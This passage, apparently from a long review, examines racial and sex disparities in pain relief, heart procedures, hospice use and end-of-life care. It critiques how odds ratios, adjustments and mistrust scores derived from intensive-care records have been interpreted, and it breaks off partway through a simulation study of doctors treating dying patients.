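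A similar gap appears before patients reach hospital. In *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia*, Brunson, Miller and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.8 million American ambulance records of injured patients from 2019 to 2021. Crews were almost as likely to record a pain score for Black patients as for White patients (adjusted odds ratio 0.96). But among patients who rated their pain at 7 or more out of 10, Black patients had 0.53 times the odds of receiving an opioid or ketamine. The paper misreads this odds ratio as a ratio of rates when it describes Black patients as about half as likely to get relief. If crews treated 40% of White patients in severe pain, for example, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean they treated about 26% of Black patients. Race was missing from 15.6% of the records, but the result barely changed when the researchers estimated the missing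 entries from zip codes.

Fractures may be an exception. In *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*, Jehle, Paul and colleagues compared Black and White emergency patients of the same age and sex at 57 American healthcare organisations. In 2003–2008, 14.4% of Black and 20.7% of White patients with a broken long bone received an opioid by the next day. By 2021–2023 the figures were 45.0% and 44.8%. *Analgesic use in ED patients with long-bone fractures* (2023) also found no significant racial difference in national survey data for 2016–2019. A fracture shows up on an X-ray, so doctors depend less on the patient's word than with back pain or a headache.

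The early figures in Jehle and colleagues' study look too low, though. Their paper cites older national research in which 31% of White patients received opioids for a range of painful conditions, and it would be odd if people with broken bones received them less often. Incomplete drug records may account for some of the apparent progress. The study also drew mostly on academic centres and their satellites. Hispanic patients have not caught up in similar data. In *Analgesia Disparities in Hispanic vs White Patients with Long Bone Fractures* (2026), 42.0% of them received an opioid in 2019–2024, compared with 49.3% of matched White patients. Neither study matched patients by hospital, so part of this gap could come from where patients were treated.

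The gap in opioid prescribing between Black and White patients varies by setting. In *Black Patients Are Administered Opioid Pain Medications Less Often*, Wong, Jensen and colleagues (2024) examined 2.4 million emergency visits by people in their thirties between 2022 and early 2024. Black patients received opioids less often than White patients with similar pulse rates and blood pressure, although neither measure tracks pain reliably. In American primary care, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* found that doctors prescribed opioids at 15.6% of Black patients' pain visits and 14.5% of White patients', a difference that could be due to chance.

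*Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* reports that Black inpatients received a higher average daily opioid dose than White inpatients, equivalent to 81 milligrams of morphine compared with 58. Statistical adjustment reversed the comparison, giving averages of 83 milligrams for Black patients and 128 for White patients. The size of the correction is a reason for caution, because the model more than doubled the White average and barely changed the Black one.

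Some researchers argue that receiving fewer opioids protected Black patients from addiction. Thompson and Stathi, writing in Fortune (2023), reject this because overdose rates have traditionally been lower among Black people than White people. This reply is weak, because overdose rates would also be lower if fewer prescriptions did protect people. A better reply is that any protection did not last. *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction* notes that overdose death rates among Black people eventually overtook those among White people, and that prescription data miss opioids obtained in other ways.

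The case for limiting opioids because of addiction is weakest for people who are dying. *Racial Disparities in Analgesic and Psychiatric Medication Use During End-Of-Life Care* reports that among patients with advanced colorectal cancer, Black patients had lower odds of receiving opioids than White patients (odds ratio 0.86), while Hispanic patients had higher odds (1.12). Records like these rarely show whether a patient turned a drug down. Fear of addiction could lead some patients to refuse opioids. Some medical trainees hold false beliefs about Black patients' pain, and such beliefs could lead clinicians to offer them less pain relief.

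### Pain relief by sex

The clearest evidence of sex differences comes from *Gender disparity in analgesic treatment of emergency department patients* (2008), which enrolled 981 adults as they arrived at one urban emergency department with acute abdominal pain in 2004 and 2005. Men and women gave similar average pain scores, but 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Women also waited longer for pain relief, a median of 65 minutes compared with 49 for men.

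Abdominal pain has different causes in women and men, some of which require different drugs. The researchers therefore excluded pregnant women from the start and repeated the comparison without sex-specific diagnoses. The gap shrank only slightly, to 47% of women and 56% of men. After adjustment for age, race, urgency and pain score, women were still 13% to 25% less likely to receive an opioid.

Later studies found similar disparities. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024) analyzed 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in two countries and found that doctors of both sexes prescribed less pain relief to women than to men with the same pain scores. Nurses were also 10% less likely to record women's scores. *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* (2026) found that women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for pain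 relief. *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain* found a raw difference of 19 minutes. After adjustment for urgency, pain score and how patients arrived, women waited 13% longer, but the study found no clear difference among younger adults.

In *Unequal Relief*, a study of 2,168 people with cardiac chest pain at a Utah hospital, the sex difference in morphine use reversed after statistical adjustment (Druck, Al Kurdi and colleagues, 2026). Slightly more women (43.6%) than men (42.0%) received morphine, but men's adjusted odds of receiving it were 1.28 times women's. Staff had classed a smaller share of women as urgent (35.8% compared with 51.0%) and given a smaller share nitroglycerin, a drug that often relieves the pain without morphine. Both reflect earlier judgements by staff, so the adjusted ratio compares men and women whom staff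 had already classed and treated differently. The hospital's data included no pain scores, and there was no sex difference for fentanyl, the other opioid in the study.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) detected no overall racial or sex difference in chat models' decisions about pain. They call the human evidence on sex less uniform than the evidence on race. That seems right, since *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* cites several emergency-department studies in which women received at least as much pain relief as men.

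### Opening blocked heart arteries

In a STEMI, the most dangerous common type of heart attack, a clot usually blocks an artery completely. The standard treatment is percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the artery and opens it with a balloon. *Disparities by Race and Ethnicity in Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* covers 139,629 STEMI patients who came to American emergency departments between 2011 and 2021. It found that 60.6% of Black, 66.9% of Hispanic and 69.0% of White patients had PCI at the first hospital they reached.

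These are raw rates, but some of the obvious explanations don't account well for the gap. Hospitals transferred 9.3% of Black and 8.6% of White patients elsewhere, a difference too small to matter much. Black patients were more likely to arrive at large or academic hospitals, which are presumably better equipped for PCI. But they also had more other illnesses, which could have made doctors more reluctant to operate.

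Black patients may also have had fewer procedures because they had less artery disease to treat. *How Sex and Race/Ethnicity Influence Interventional Cardiology Outcomes*, a 2026 review, reports that Black patients who undergo PCI often have less extensive artery disease than White patients. This could explain fewer procedures for chronic heart disease, but it is a less convincing explanation for STEMI, which usually involves one blocked artery. *Ethnic disparities in mortality from acute coronary syndromes*, a 2026 meta-analysis, suggests that symptoms play a part. Black patients more often report breathlessness than chest pain, and breathless patients are less likely to have an artery opened. The meta-analysis found 9% higher mortality among Black patients after a STEMI, but no clear difference after NSTEMI, a type of heart attack in which the blockage is usually partial and treatment less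 urgent. This is roughly what one would expect if delayed treatment caused the extra deaths, although the STEMI figure comes from only 11 studies.

Age and disease matter even more when comparing women with men. National English data in *Intersectionality of inequalities in revascularization and outcomes for acute coronary syndrome* show that fewer women than men had an artery opened or bypassed within 30 days, for every type of heart attack and for unstable angina. Frail patients were also less likely to have these procedures. In *Sex-based analysis of NSTEMI processes of care and outcomes by hospital*, which covers 305,014 patients in England and Wales, the median age was 77 for women and 69 for men. Women were more likely to have a high-risk score (82% compared with 71%) but less likely to be under a cardiologist's care (44% compared with 52%).

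Many women who have the symptoms of a heart attack have no significantly narrowed artery for doctors to open. *Contemporary Data on Sex Differences in Coronary Angiography Findings* reports on Swedish patients having their first angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, after an NSTEMI or unstable angina. The angiogram showed no significant narrowing in 40.9% of women and 17.2% of men. If doctors had opened arteries in all the patients with a significant narrowing, and only in them, they would have treated 59% of these women and 83% of these men, a raw gap of 24 percentage points with no unfairness at that stage.

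The same problem affects comparisons after a cardiac arrest. In *Coronary angiography and reperfusion therapy following out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in women*, 57% of women and 69% of men who had an angiogram went on to have an artery opened or bypassed, but more of the women had normal arteries. *Age and gender disparities in administration of opioid for cardiac chest pain* cites an estimate that gender disparity accounts for about a third of women's lower use of PCI. But adjusting for the angiogram leaves out any woman whose doctor never ordered one.

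### Hospice and place of death

American hospices treat pain and distress in people whom doctors expect to die within about six months, and patients generally give up treatment aimed at a cure. In *Hospice Utilization and Place of Death by Dementia Diagnosis and Race/Ethnicity*, Jarrín, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied nearly two million people who died in 2018 while on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Among them, 55.8% of White patients had used hospice, compared with 46.2% of Hispanic, 44.5% of Asian American, 42.7% of Black and 42.1% of American Indian patients.

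Illness does not seem to explain the gap in hospice use between Black and White patients. Among 5,058 people who died with dementia, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Hospice Use and Hospitalizations at End-of-Life* found that Black patients had 0.65 times the odds of White patients of using hospice, after adjustment for age, education, disability and other traits. Women's odds were 1.19 times men's. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Hospice Use Among Medicaid-Only and Dual-Eligible Decedents* also found lower use among Black patients and higher use among women, in people on Medicaid, the programme for those with low incomes. Women in that study were also less likely than men to enter hospice only in their last week. Research on cancer patients is less consistent, and *Clinically informed machine learning elucidates the shape of hospice racial disparities* lists several studies that found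 no racial difference.

*Racial disparities in in-hospital death and hospice use among nursing home residents* (Zheng, Mukamel and colleagues, 2011) linked nursing-home assessments to insurance claims for 49,048 residents of 555 homes in New York State who died between 2005 and 2007. Of the Black residents, 40.3% died in hospital, compared with 24.1% of the White residents. But among residents of the same home, the odds ratio for Black versus White residents was 0.95 for dying in hospital (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) and 0.90 for using hospice (0.79 to 1.02).

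### How a gap can arise with none inside any home

An invented example with two nursing homes shows how both results can be true. Home A, where most residents are White, sends few dying residents to hospital, while Home B, where most are Black, sends many. Each home treats its Black and White residents the same.

| Invented example | White residents who died | Of these, in hospital | Black residents who died | Of these, in hospital |
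|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Home B | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Both homes | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 44 (44%) |

Within each home, Black and White residents have the same rate. The combined rate for White residents is close to Home A's 20% because 80 of the 100 lived there. The combined rate for Black residents is close to Home B's 50% because most of them lived there. The combined rates differ by 18 percentage points, although no member of staff treated anyone differently because of race. A model trained on these records could reproduce the gap from the name of the home, without seeing a resident's race.

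Zheng and colleagues' data resemble this example. The odds of dying in hospital rose by 22% for all residents of a home with each increase of ten percentage points in its share of Black residents. At that rate, residents of a home where the share was 50 points higher would have about 2.7 times the odds. If such a home was calling ambulances because nobody on duty at night could manage a dying resident, more night nurses might reduce hospital deaths.

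Black residents had fewer DNR and do-not-hospitalise orders and more feeding tubes. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the gap to these differences and only the remainder to the homes' general practices. The odds ratio of 0.95 therefore seems to compare residents who already had similar orders. If staff discussed those orders less often with Black residents than with White residents of the same home, the adjustment would have hidden that difference.

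Some gaps also arise within institutions. *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction* cites research that attributes about 60% of the gap between Black and White patients in opioid prescriptions for back pain to discrimination by individual clinicians.

### Less treatment in some places, more in others

Black patients receive fewer opioids in emergency departments and fewer artery-opening procedures, but more aggressive care at the end of life, so "undertreatment" describes only some of these records. Ornstein, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Racial Disparities in Hospice Use and End-of-Life Treatment Intensity*, studied 1,212 deaths and found that Black patients used hospice less than White patients, whatever the cause of death. Black patients were also more likely to have intensive treatment and repeated hospital stays in their last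 six months. Their lower rate of DNR orders is consistent with this more aggressive care.

One possible explanation is that the treatments Black patients receive less often usually depend on a clinician believing a report of pain, making a referral or starting a difficult conversation. Clinicians give CPR by default, so a patient who gets less of their attention would receive less pain relief and more CPR. Emergency PCI fits this explanation less well because hospitals have standing routines for it.

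Like Black patients, women often receive less pain relief and fewer heart procedures, but near death they use hospice more than men and more often have limits on their treatment. Some of this may be good care, since women in these studies are often older and may have made their wishes clearer. A model that had learned only to recommend less treatment for women would match most of these records. The same rule applied to Black patients would match the records on pain and heart attacks but not those on the last months of life, which show more treatment.

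## Studies of patients' wishes, communication and trust

Black patients in America have fewer DNR orders than White patients and receive more intensive treatment before they die. Some of this difference reflects patients' wishes, since Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to tell interviewers that they want life-prolonging treatment. It is hard to say how much of the difference these wishes explain, because patients' answers may depend on whether CPR was poorly explained to them or whether they expect to be neglected.

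### What patients say they want

An advance directive is a legal document stating what treatment a person wants. Relias Media's *Blacks and Whites, but Not Hispanics, Increasing Advance Directive Completion* describes an analysis of 7,177 deaths. Among people with a directive, 23.8% of Black people had chosen prolonged care, compared with 13.3% of Hispanic people and 3.3% of White people. About three-quarters of Black people with a directive had not asked for prolonged care. However, 15% of Black people had a directive, compared with 51.7% of White people. Hospitals give full treatment by default, so people who want it have less reason to write a directive, and the 23.8% may underestimate the share of all Black people who wanted prolonged care.

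Patients' answers also depend on the options they are given. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute press release *Black patients with terminal cancer more likely to choose aggressive care* describes interviews that asked whether patients would want doctors to do everything possible to keep them alive, even if they were going to die. More Black than White patients said yes. *Disparities in Advance Care Planning* offered 428 seriously ill older people a middle option if they became very sick with COVID-19, which was to try life-prolonging treatment and switch to comfort care if it did not help. Most chose this option, which a yes-or-no question would not have allowed.

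Some differences in opinion are also mild. In *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Black respondents agreed most with continuing treatment for themselves or a relative after brain death, and White respondents agreed least. But even the average Black response fell between neutral and "somewhat agree".

A patient's preference is informed only if the patient knows roughly what the treatment can do. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, found that older people in Switzerland who overestimated survival after CPR were more likely to want it. If American doctors explain the chances of survival less clearly to Black patients, that would account for some of the racial difference in wishes.

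### Wishes compared with the care that followed

To find out whether patients get the treatment they want, researchers have to ask them before they die and then follow them. For *Racial differences in predictors of intensive end-of-life care*, Loggers, Maciejewski and colleagues (2009) interviewed 68 Black and 234 White Americans who had stage IV cancer. The patients died a median of 116 days after the first interview, and the researchers then asked the relatives or friends who had looked after them what treatment the patients had received. Care counted as "intensive" if the patient received CPR, a ventilator or both, and then died in an intensive-care unit.

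Black patients wanted intensive care more often than White patients, and their adjusted odds of receiving it in the last week of life were 3.04 times as high. No White patient who reported a DNR order at the first interview received intensive care in that week, but some Black patients with orders did. Among Black patients, the odds of intensive care for those with an order were 0.65 times the odds for those without one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62).

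Loggers and colleagues conclude that DNR orders were not associated with care for Black patients, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. An odds ratio of 0.65 would be worthwhile protection if it were real, and with 68 patients, only a minority of whom had orders, it cannot be distinguished from no protection. The cases in which Black patients had orders and still received intensive care are more informative, though a DNR order does not rule out a ventilator, and some patients may have changed their minds in the months after the interview.

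Dana-Farber's *Black cancer patients less likely than whites to receive the end-of-life care* attributes a few of these cases to missing orders. Orders went missing when a different friend or relative took over the patient's care, or when the patient arrived at an unfamiliar hospital. Without the paperwork, doctors who had to decide quickly felt obliged to give every possible treatment. Black and White patients in the study reported similar trust in their doctors and were about equally likely to have discussed the end of life with them, so neither trust nor these discussions easily explain the gap.

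The press release also states that White patients who wanted aggressive care were three times more likely to get it than Black patients who wanted it. The study does not show this. Among White patients, those who wanted intensive care had 13.20 times the odds of receiving it of those who did not. Among Black patients, the ratio was 4.46. The first ratio is about three times the second, but each compares patients only with others of the same race. If, for example, 2% of White patients and 8% of Black patients who did not want intensive care received it anyway, the ratios would imply that 21% of White patients and 28% of Black patients who wanted it received it. Black patients would then be more likely to receive intensive care whether they wanted it or not, and their wishes would have a smaller effect on their odds of receiving it.

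### Whether talking helps

Mack, Paulk and colleagues (2010), in *Racial disparities in the outcomes of communication on medical care*, examined end-of-life conversations in a cohort of 71 Black and 261 White patients with advanced cancer. Similar shares of Black patients (35.3%) and White patients (38.4%) had discussed the end of life with a doctor, yet 19.7% of Black patients received life-prolonging care near death, compared with 6.9% of White patients. The cohort probably includes many of the same people as the study by Loggers and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings.

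Black patients who had talked with a doctor had 4.25 times the odds of having a DNR order, which suggests that the conversations affected the paperwork. But Black patients with orders had higher odds of life-prolonging care than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.57, p = 0.58). Loggers and colleagues' estimate was below 1. Such variation is unsurprising because, based on Mack and colleagues' percentages, only about 14 Black patients received life-prolonging care.

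Among White patients, by contrast, conversations were associated with less life-prolonging care. The conversations may not be the reason, because patients who already want less treatment may be more willing to discuss dying.

*End-of-Life Care for Older Adults With Dementia by Race and Ethnicity* found a similar mismatch in Medicare records. Black and Hispanic patients were more likely than White patients to have had counselling about future care, but still received more intensive treatment before death. The differences remained when the researchers compared patients of the same doctor. The researchers suggest that cultural values and preferences may be responsible. But the same doctor can communicate better with some patients than with others. AJMC's *communication disparities contribute to care disparities* cites research in which cancer doctors' discussions of the goals of care were three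 minutes shorter with minority patients. Doctors also have more opportunities to counsel patients who spend more time in hospital, which could produce the mismatch by itself.

Having a doctor of the same race may make a planning conversation slightly more likely. *The Impact of Race and Physician–Patient Racial Concordance*, which covers 390,392 hospital stays, found a modest increase for Black, White and Hispanic patients alike, but some pairings of different races also had higher rates.

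Recording more patients' wishes does not necessarily spare them unwanted treatment. *Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned clinics either to continue as usual or to offer older patients trained planning facilitators, checklists and forms. Among patients with no recorded wishes at the start, 12.0% of those in the programme's clinics had some a year later, compared with 6.6% in the other clinics. The effect was weaker for Black patients. But among seriously ill patients who died, 28.8% of those from the programme's clinics had potentially burdensome care in their last six months, compared with 20.9% of those from the other clinics. Only 1,181 of the programme's 22,949 patients had a conversation with a facilitator, so the conversations alone seem unlikely to have caused this difference.

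### The claim that Black patients "voluntarily seek" intensive care

In its 2020 press release *Study Documents Racial Differences in U.S. Hospice Use*, Johns Hopkins Medicine said that Black patients "voluntarily seek" substantially more intensive treatment near death. The release described Ornstein and colleagues' study of 1,212 deaths. In the last six months of life, 34.7% of the Black patients and 17.8% of the White patients had at least one intensive procedure, and 8.2% and 2.6%, respectively, had CPR.

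Ornstein and colleagues do not report that anyone sought these procedures. They took their treatment data from insurance claims, and they list the lack of detailed data on patients' and families' preferences among the study's limitations. A claim for CPR looks the same whether the patient had asked for it, nobody had raised the subject, or the patient had refused it and the ambulance crew never saw the form. Similarly, a patient with no hospice claim may have declined hospice or never heard of it.

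Among people who died of cancer, Ornstein and colleagues found no statistically significant racial difference in hospice use, hospital stays or intensive procedures. If Black patients generally preferred more intensive treatment at the end of life, one would expect a difference in cancer too. The researchers suggest that doctors can predict death from cancer more easily and that hospice care is better established for cancer patients. But the study included only 81 Black patients who died of cancer, so it could have missed a real difference.

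### Distrust and its causes

Researchers often attribute Black patients' reluctance to limit treatment to medical mistrust, meaning suspicion of health workers and the health system. Brown, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives About Racism and Patient-Clinician Communication Among Black Adults With Serious Illness*, interviewed 25 patients at a public hospital in Washington State. Most trusted a doctor who recommended a procedure more than one who advised against it. One patient believed hospitals had technology to keep people alive but did not use it for people of colour. A patient who believes this is likely to take a doctor's suggestion of a DNR order as confirmation.

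The patients talked about clinicians who had dismissed what they said about their own bodies. One participant with heart failure described leaving a hospital visibly swollen after staff said they could do nothing. A second hospital then drained about 15 litres of fluid. Distrust is reasonable after an experience like that. The patients did not mention the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Not everyone wanted maximal treatment, and one participant was keen to discuss DNR orders and feeding tubes for the sake of dignity and quality of life.

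Cueva, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness*, measured mistrust in 72 patients, including the 25 interviewees. Patients rated their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 5, and the mean total was 36.6 out of a possible 60. Cueva and colleagues call this high, but a patient who answered "neutral" to everything would score 36, and the study had no White patients for comparison. Respondents agreed most strongly that doctors do not take Black patients' complaints seriously and do not treat Black patients the same as other patients. On average, they disagreed slightly with the general statement that Black people cannot trust doctors. The interviewees had a higher mean score, 40.1, so their accounts probably overstate the distrust in the wider group.

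Distrust does not seem to stop Black patients from planning their care. Ejem, Platt and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Readiness to Engage in Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults*, surveyed 428 African American and 364 White people with serious illness in five southern states. The two groups were about equally ready to discuss and record their wishes, and neither trust in clinicians nor experiences of discrimination predicted readiness. But all the participants had joined a trial of advance care planning, which the most distrustful patients would probably have avoided. A patient who is ready to plan can also still intend to ask for every possible treatment.

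### Mistrust scores from intensive-care records

In *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2018) tried to infer trust from the records of patients in the MIMIC-III database, who were never surveyed about it. Other researchers later used the same database to train and probe clinical language models.

For the first score, the researchers searched the notes for signs that a patient had not complied with medical advice. An earlier version of the work, *Modeling Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, reports finding such signs in only 464 of 48,273 admissions. The researchers then took 620 yes-or-no facts from coded chart entries, such as whether staff had restrained the patient, recorded pain or held a family meeting. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each fact raised or lowered the odds that the notes mentioned noncompliance. Each patient's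 mistrust score was the resulting probability, so even patients whose notes never mentioned noncompliance received one.

The model gave an entry for agitation a weight of 0.70, which doubles the odds (e^0.70 ≈ 2). An entry describing the patient as alert had a weight of −1.02, which cuts the odds by nearly two-thirds. Severe pain and not being ready to learn about the illness also raised the score.

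The second score used the same chart entries to predict whether a patient would have an autopsy, on the theory that families who suspect a mistake are more likely to want one. The third instead used off-the-shelf software to rate how negative the notes' language was. Black patients had higher median mistrust than White patients on the noncompliance and language scores. They did not clearly have higher median mistrust on the autopsy score, even though 38.5% of Black patients had autopsies, compared with 24.3% of White patients.

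Boag and colleagues then compared how long patients spent on a ventilator, first by race and then by each score. They limited the comparison to patients who died in hospital or went on to a hospice or skilled nursing facility.

| Groups compared | Gap in median ventilation time |
|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 832 minutes (about 14 hours) |
| High and low mistrust, noncompliance score | 2,580 minutes (43 hours) |
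| High and low mistrust, autopsy score | 1,559 minutes (26 hours) |
| High and low mistrust, language score | 570 minutes (9.5 hours) |

The noncompliance gap is three times the racial gap, so the researchers suggest that mistrust may be one of the causes of the racial gap. The earlier version shows the same pattern with different figures, 550 minutes by race and 2,150 by mistrust.

### Why the larger gap does not show that mistrust is the cause

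The mistrust groups were bound to look more different than the racial groups. To match the number of Black patients, Boag and colleagues put the 510 patients with the highest mistrust scores, about a tenth of the total, in one group and the other 4,810 in the second. If scores follow a bell curve, the first group's average is about two standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the second's. Black and White patients differ far less, with median language scores 0.046 standard deviations apart in the earlier version.

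If a difference of two standard deviations in the language score goes with a 570-minute difference in ventilation, a difference of 0.046 standard deviations goes with roughly 13 minutes, which would explain almost none of the 832-minute racial gap. For the noncompliance score to explain the whole gap, Black patients would have to score about 0.6 standard deviations higher than White patients on average. Boag and colleagues report only that Black patients' median was higher. A better test would compare Black and White patients with equal mistrust scores and measure the remaining gap.

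It is also doubtful that the scores measure mistrust. Patients on ventilators are often sedated or confused, and staff may restrain them to stop them pulling out the tube. They are also less likely to be alert, which is the chart entry that lowers the noncompliance score most. Another entry is about a breathing test that staff use to judge whether a patient can come off a ventilator. Long ventilation could therefore cause a high mistrust score, instead of the other way round.

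Boag and colleagues considered whether the scores just measured how ill patients were. They found almost no correlation between the noncompliance score and two standard severity scores (0.05 and 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match). But 13.7% of patients in the top quarter for noncompliance died in hospital, compared with 4.4% in the bottom quarter. The noncompliance score evidently reflects a danger that the severity scores miss, and delirium is a more obvious candidate than distrust.

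The 832-minute difference is not necessarily a disparity, because the comparison did not adjust for age. The Black patients in this part of the study were younger than the White patients (about 71 versus 78), and doctors may well continue ventilation longer for younger patients.

Boag and colleagues acknowledge that a patient labelled noncompliant may have missed medication because it costs too much. Brown and colleagues argue that staff use "noncompliant" for behaviour that Black patients regard as self-protection. A score built on that word may therefore reflect clinicians' opinions as much as patients' trust.

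### Predicting code status from the scores

Boag and colleagues also tested whether the mistrust scores helped a model predict which patients had a DNR order or another limit on treatment. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen patient with a limit above a randomly chosen full-code patient, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model using age, sex, length of stay and insurance reached 0.763. Adding race raised this to 0.766, and adding all three mistrust scores as well raised it to 0.782. The improvement is only slightly larger than the typical variation between repeated runs.

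If mistrustful patients refuse DNR orders, higher mistrust scores should predict fewer orders. In the full model, the autopsy score did predict fewer (weight −0.44), but the noncompliance score predicted more (+0.27). Both results can be explained without trust. Agitated patients are more likely to die, and doctors write more DNR orders for dying patients. The autopsy score falls when a patient has a healthcare proxy, someone with authority to decide on their behalf, and people who have named a proxy have often planned ahead in other ways too.

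### Telling the explanations apart

If Black patients' wishes reflect an informed preference, better information should not change them much. Researchers could give patients the survival figures for people in their condition, check that they understood them, and ask about CPR again. If the racial difference shrank, poor communication had caused part of it. The ACP-COVID study did part of this by sending older patients educational videos and training their clinicians. According to the trade publication McKnight's, 30% of Black patients then recorded their wishes, compared with 22.2% of White patients. *ACP-COVID Intervention Associated With Higher Rates of Advance Care Planning* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2022) explains that the study compared successive six-month periods, so the pandemic itself could have prompted some of the increase in recorded wishes. The figures also do not show what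 patients chose.

Researchers could test for distrust by asking patients who decline a DNR order whether they would accept one if the hospital guaranteed that all their other treatment would continue. Patients who want CPR itself would still decline, but those who fear neglect might accept. To find out whether that fear is justified, researchers would have to compare the other treatment that similar patients receive with and without an order, separately for Black and White patients.

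For either test, researchers would have to follow patients until they died, ask about their wishes more than once, and record who made the final decision. The typical interview in Loggers and colleagues' study took place four months before death, so it cannot show whether doctors ignored a patient's DNR order or the patient had changed their mind.

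## Experiments that show clinicians the same patient with a different identity

Hospital records cannot show how a doctor would have treated the same patient if that patient had been of another race or sex, but experiments come closer. Researchers write a case with fixed symptoms, test results and patient wishes, then randomly choose whether each clinician is shown a Black or a White patient, or a man or a woman. If decisions differ by more than chance would produce, the patient's apparent identity is the likely cause. The case may be a page of text (a vignette), a film of an actor, or a live actor in a mock hospital room.

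### Chest pain and a misread odds ratio

In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) showed 720 American primary care doctors a filmed interview with an actor describing chest pain. The 144 versions of the case combined two races, two sexes, two ages, two levels of risk, three types of pain and three stress-test results. The actors wore identical gowns, followed the same scripts and made the same hand movements. Each doctor saw one version and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. The doctors knew the study was about clinical decisions, but not that it was about race and sex.

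They referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients, and also 90.6% of men and 84.7% of women. Schulman and colleagues reported each comparison as an odds ratio of 0.6, which news stories reported as "40% less likely". Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarises a reply by Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, who objected that readers had mistaken an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. The published percentages support their objection.

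| Patients | Referred | Odds of referral | Odds ratio | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 90.6 ÷ 9.4 = 9.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 84.7% | 84.7 ÷ 15.3 = 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Black women only | 78.8% | 78.8 ÷ 21.2 = 3.7 | 0.39 | 0.87 |

Black patients were therefore about 7% less likely to get a referral, not 40%. It is also fair to compare how often doctors decided against a referral. They declined to refer 15.3% of Black patients and 9.4% of White patients, so Black patients were 1.6 times as likely to be turned down.

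Schwartz and colleagues also objected to the comparison itself. Doctors referred White men, White women and Black men at the same rate, about 91%. Since each group had 180 patients and 84.7% was the average for Black men and Black women, the rate for Black women must have been 2 × 84.7 − 90.6, or 78.8%, and they account for the whole difference. This reading is better than the headlines, but it is also uncertain. The test for an interaction between race and sex fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), and the confidence interval for Black men, 0.5 to 2.1, is compatible with a substantial bias against them too.

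The critics also pointed out that catheterisation is not always the best care, and nobody established that 91% was the right rate. Still, every patient in the experiment had an abnormal stress test, and the difference remained after adjusting for each doctor's own estimate of the chance of artery disease.

California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* reports that the journal's editors accepted responsibility for the overstatement, and that Schulman and colleagues conceded that odds ratios had probably confused people. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that there was still a difference in care, no matter how people reported it. The gap for Black women was 12 percentage points.

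A more serious weakness is the small number of actors. Only two played Black women, one aged 55 and one aged 70, so any quirk in their performances would look like an effect of race and sex. Solving this problem would have required recruiting more actors rather than more doctors. Doctors rated the Black women as happier and friendlier than the White women. Adjusting for these ratings left the main result unchanged, but a few rating scales cannot capture everything a doctor notices about a person.

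*The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* describes a later experiment with a similar result. Clinicians recommended the guideline treatment, immediate referral to an emergency department, in 22% of responses for a White man and 14% for a Black woman, although they assessed the two patients' conditions about equally accurately. The odds ratio is 0.58, almost the same as Schulman and colleagues' ratio for race. But because referral was uncommon here, the relative difference was larger than in their study, and the Black woman was 36% less likely to be referred. The experiment could not separate the effect of race from that of sex.

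### Treating a dying actor

Amber Barnato, the palliative care doctor who later led the COVID-19 study of 135 community hospitals, tested end-of-life decisions in a simulation published in 2011. In it, 33 hospital doctors from the Pittsburgh area each treated two actors, one Black and one White, who played older patients with end-stage cancer, dangerously low oxygen and low blood pressure.

Barnato described the experiment in 2023 on GeriPal, a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care. One patient had stomach cancer and the other had pancreatic cancer, so that doctors would not recognise the same chart and guess the study's purpose. The researchers matched the two cases for predicted risk of death and swapped the cancers between the Black and White actors. If a doctor asked, the patient would refuse to return to intensive care or have a breathing tube.

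| Decision, among 32 doctors | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about wishes on a breathing tube | 28 (88%) | 28 (88%) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 14 (44%) | 12 (38%) |
| Inserted a breathing tube | 5 (16%) | 4 (13%) |
| Started comfort measures only | 16 (50%) | 19 (59%) |

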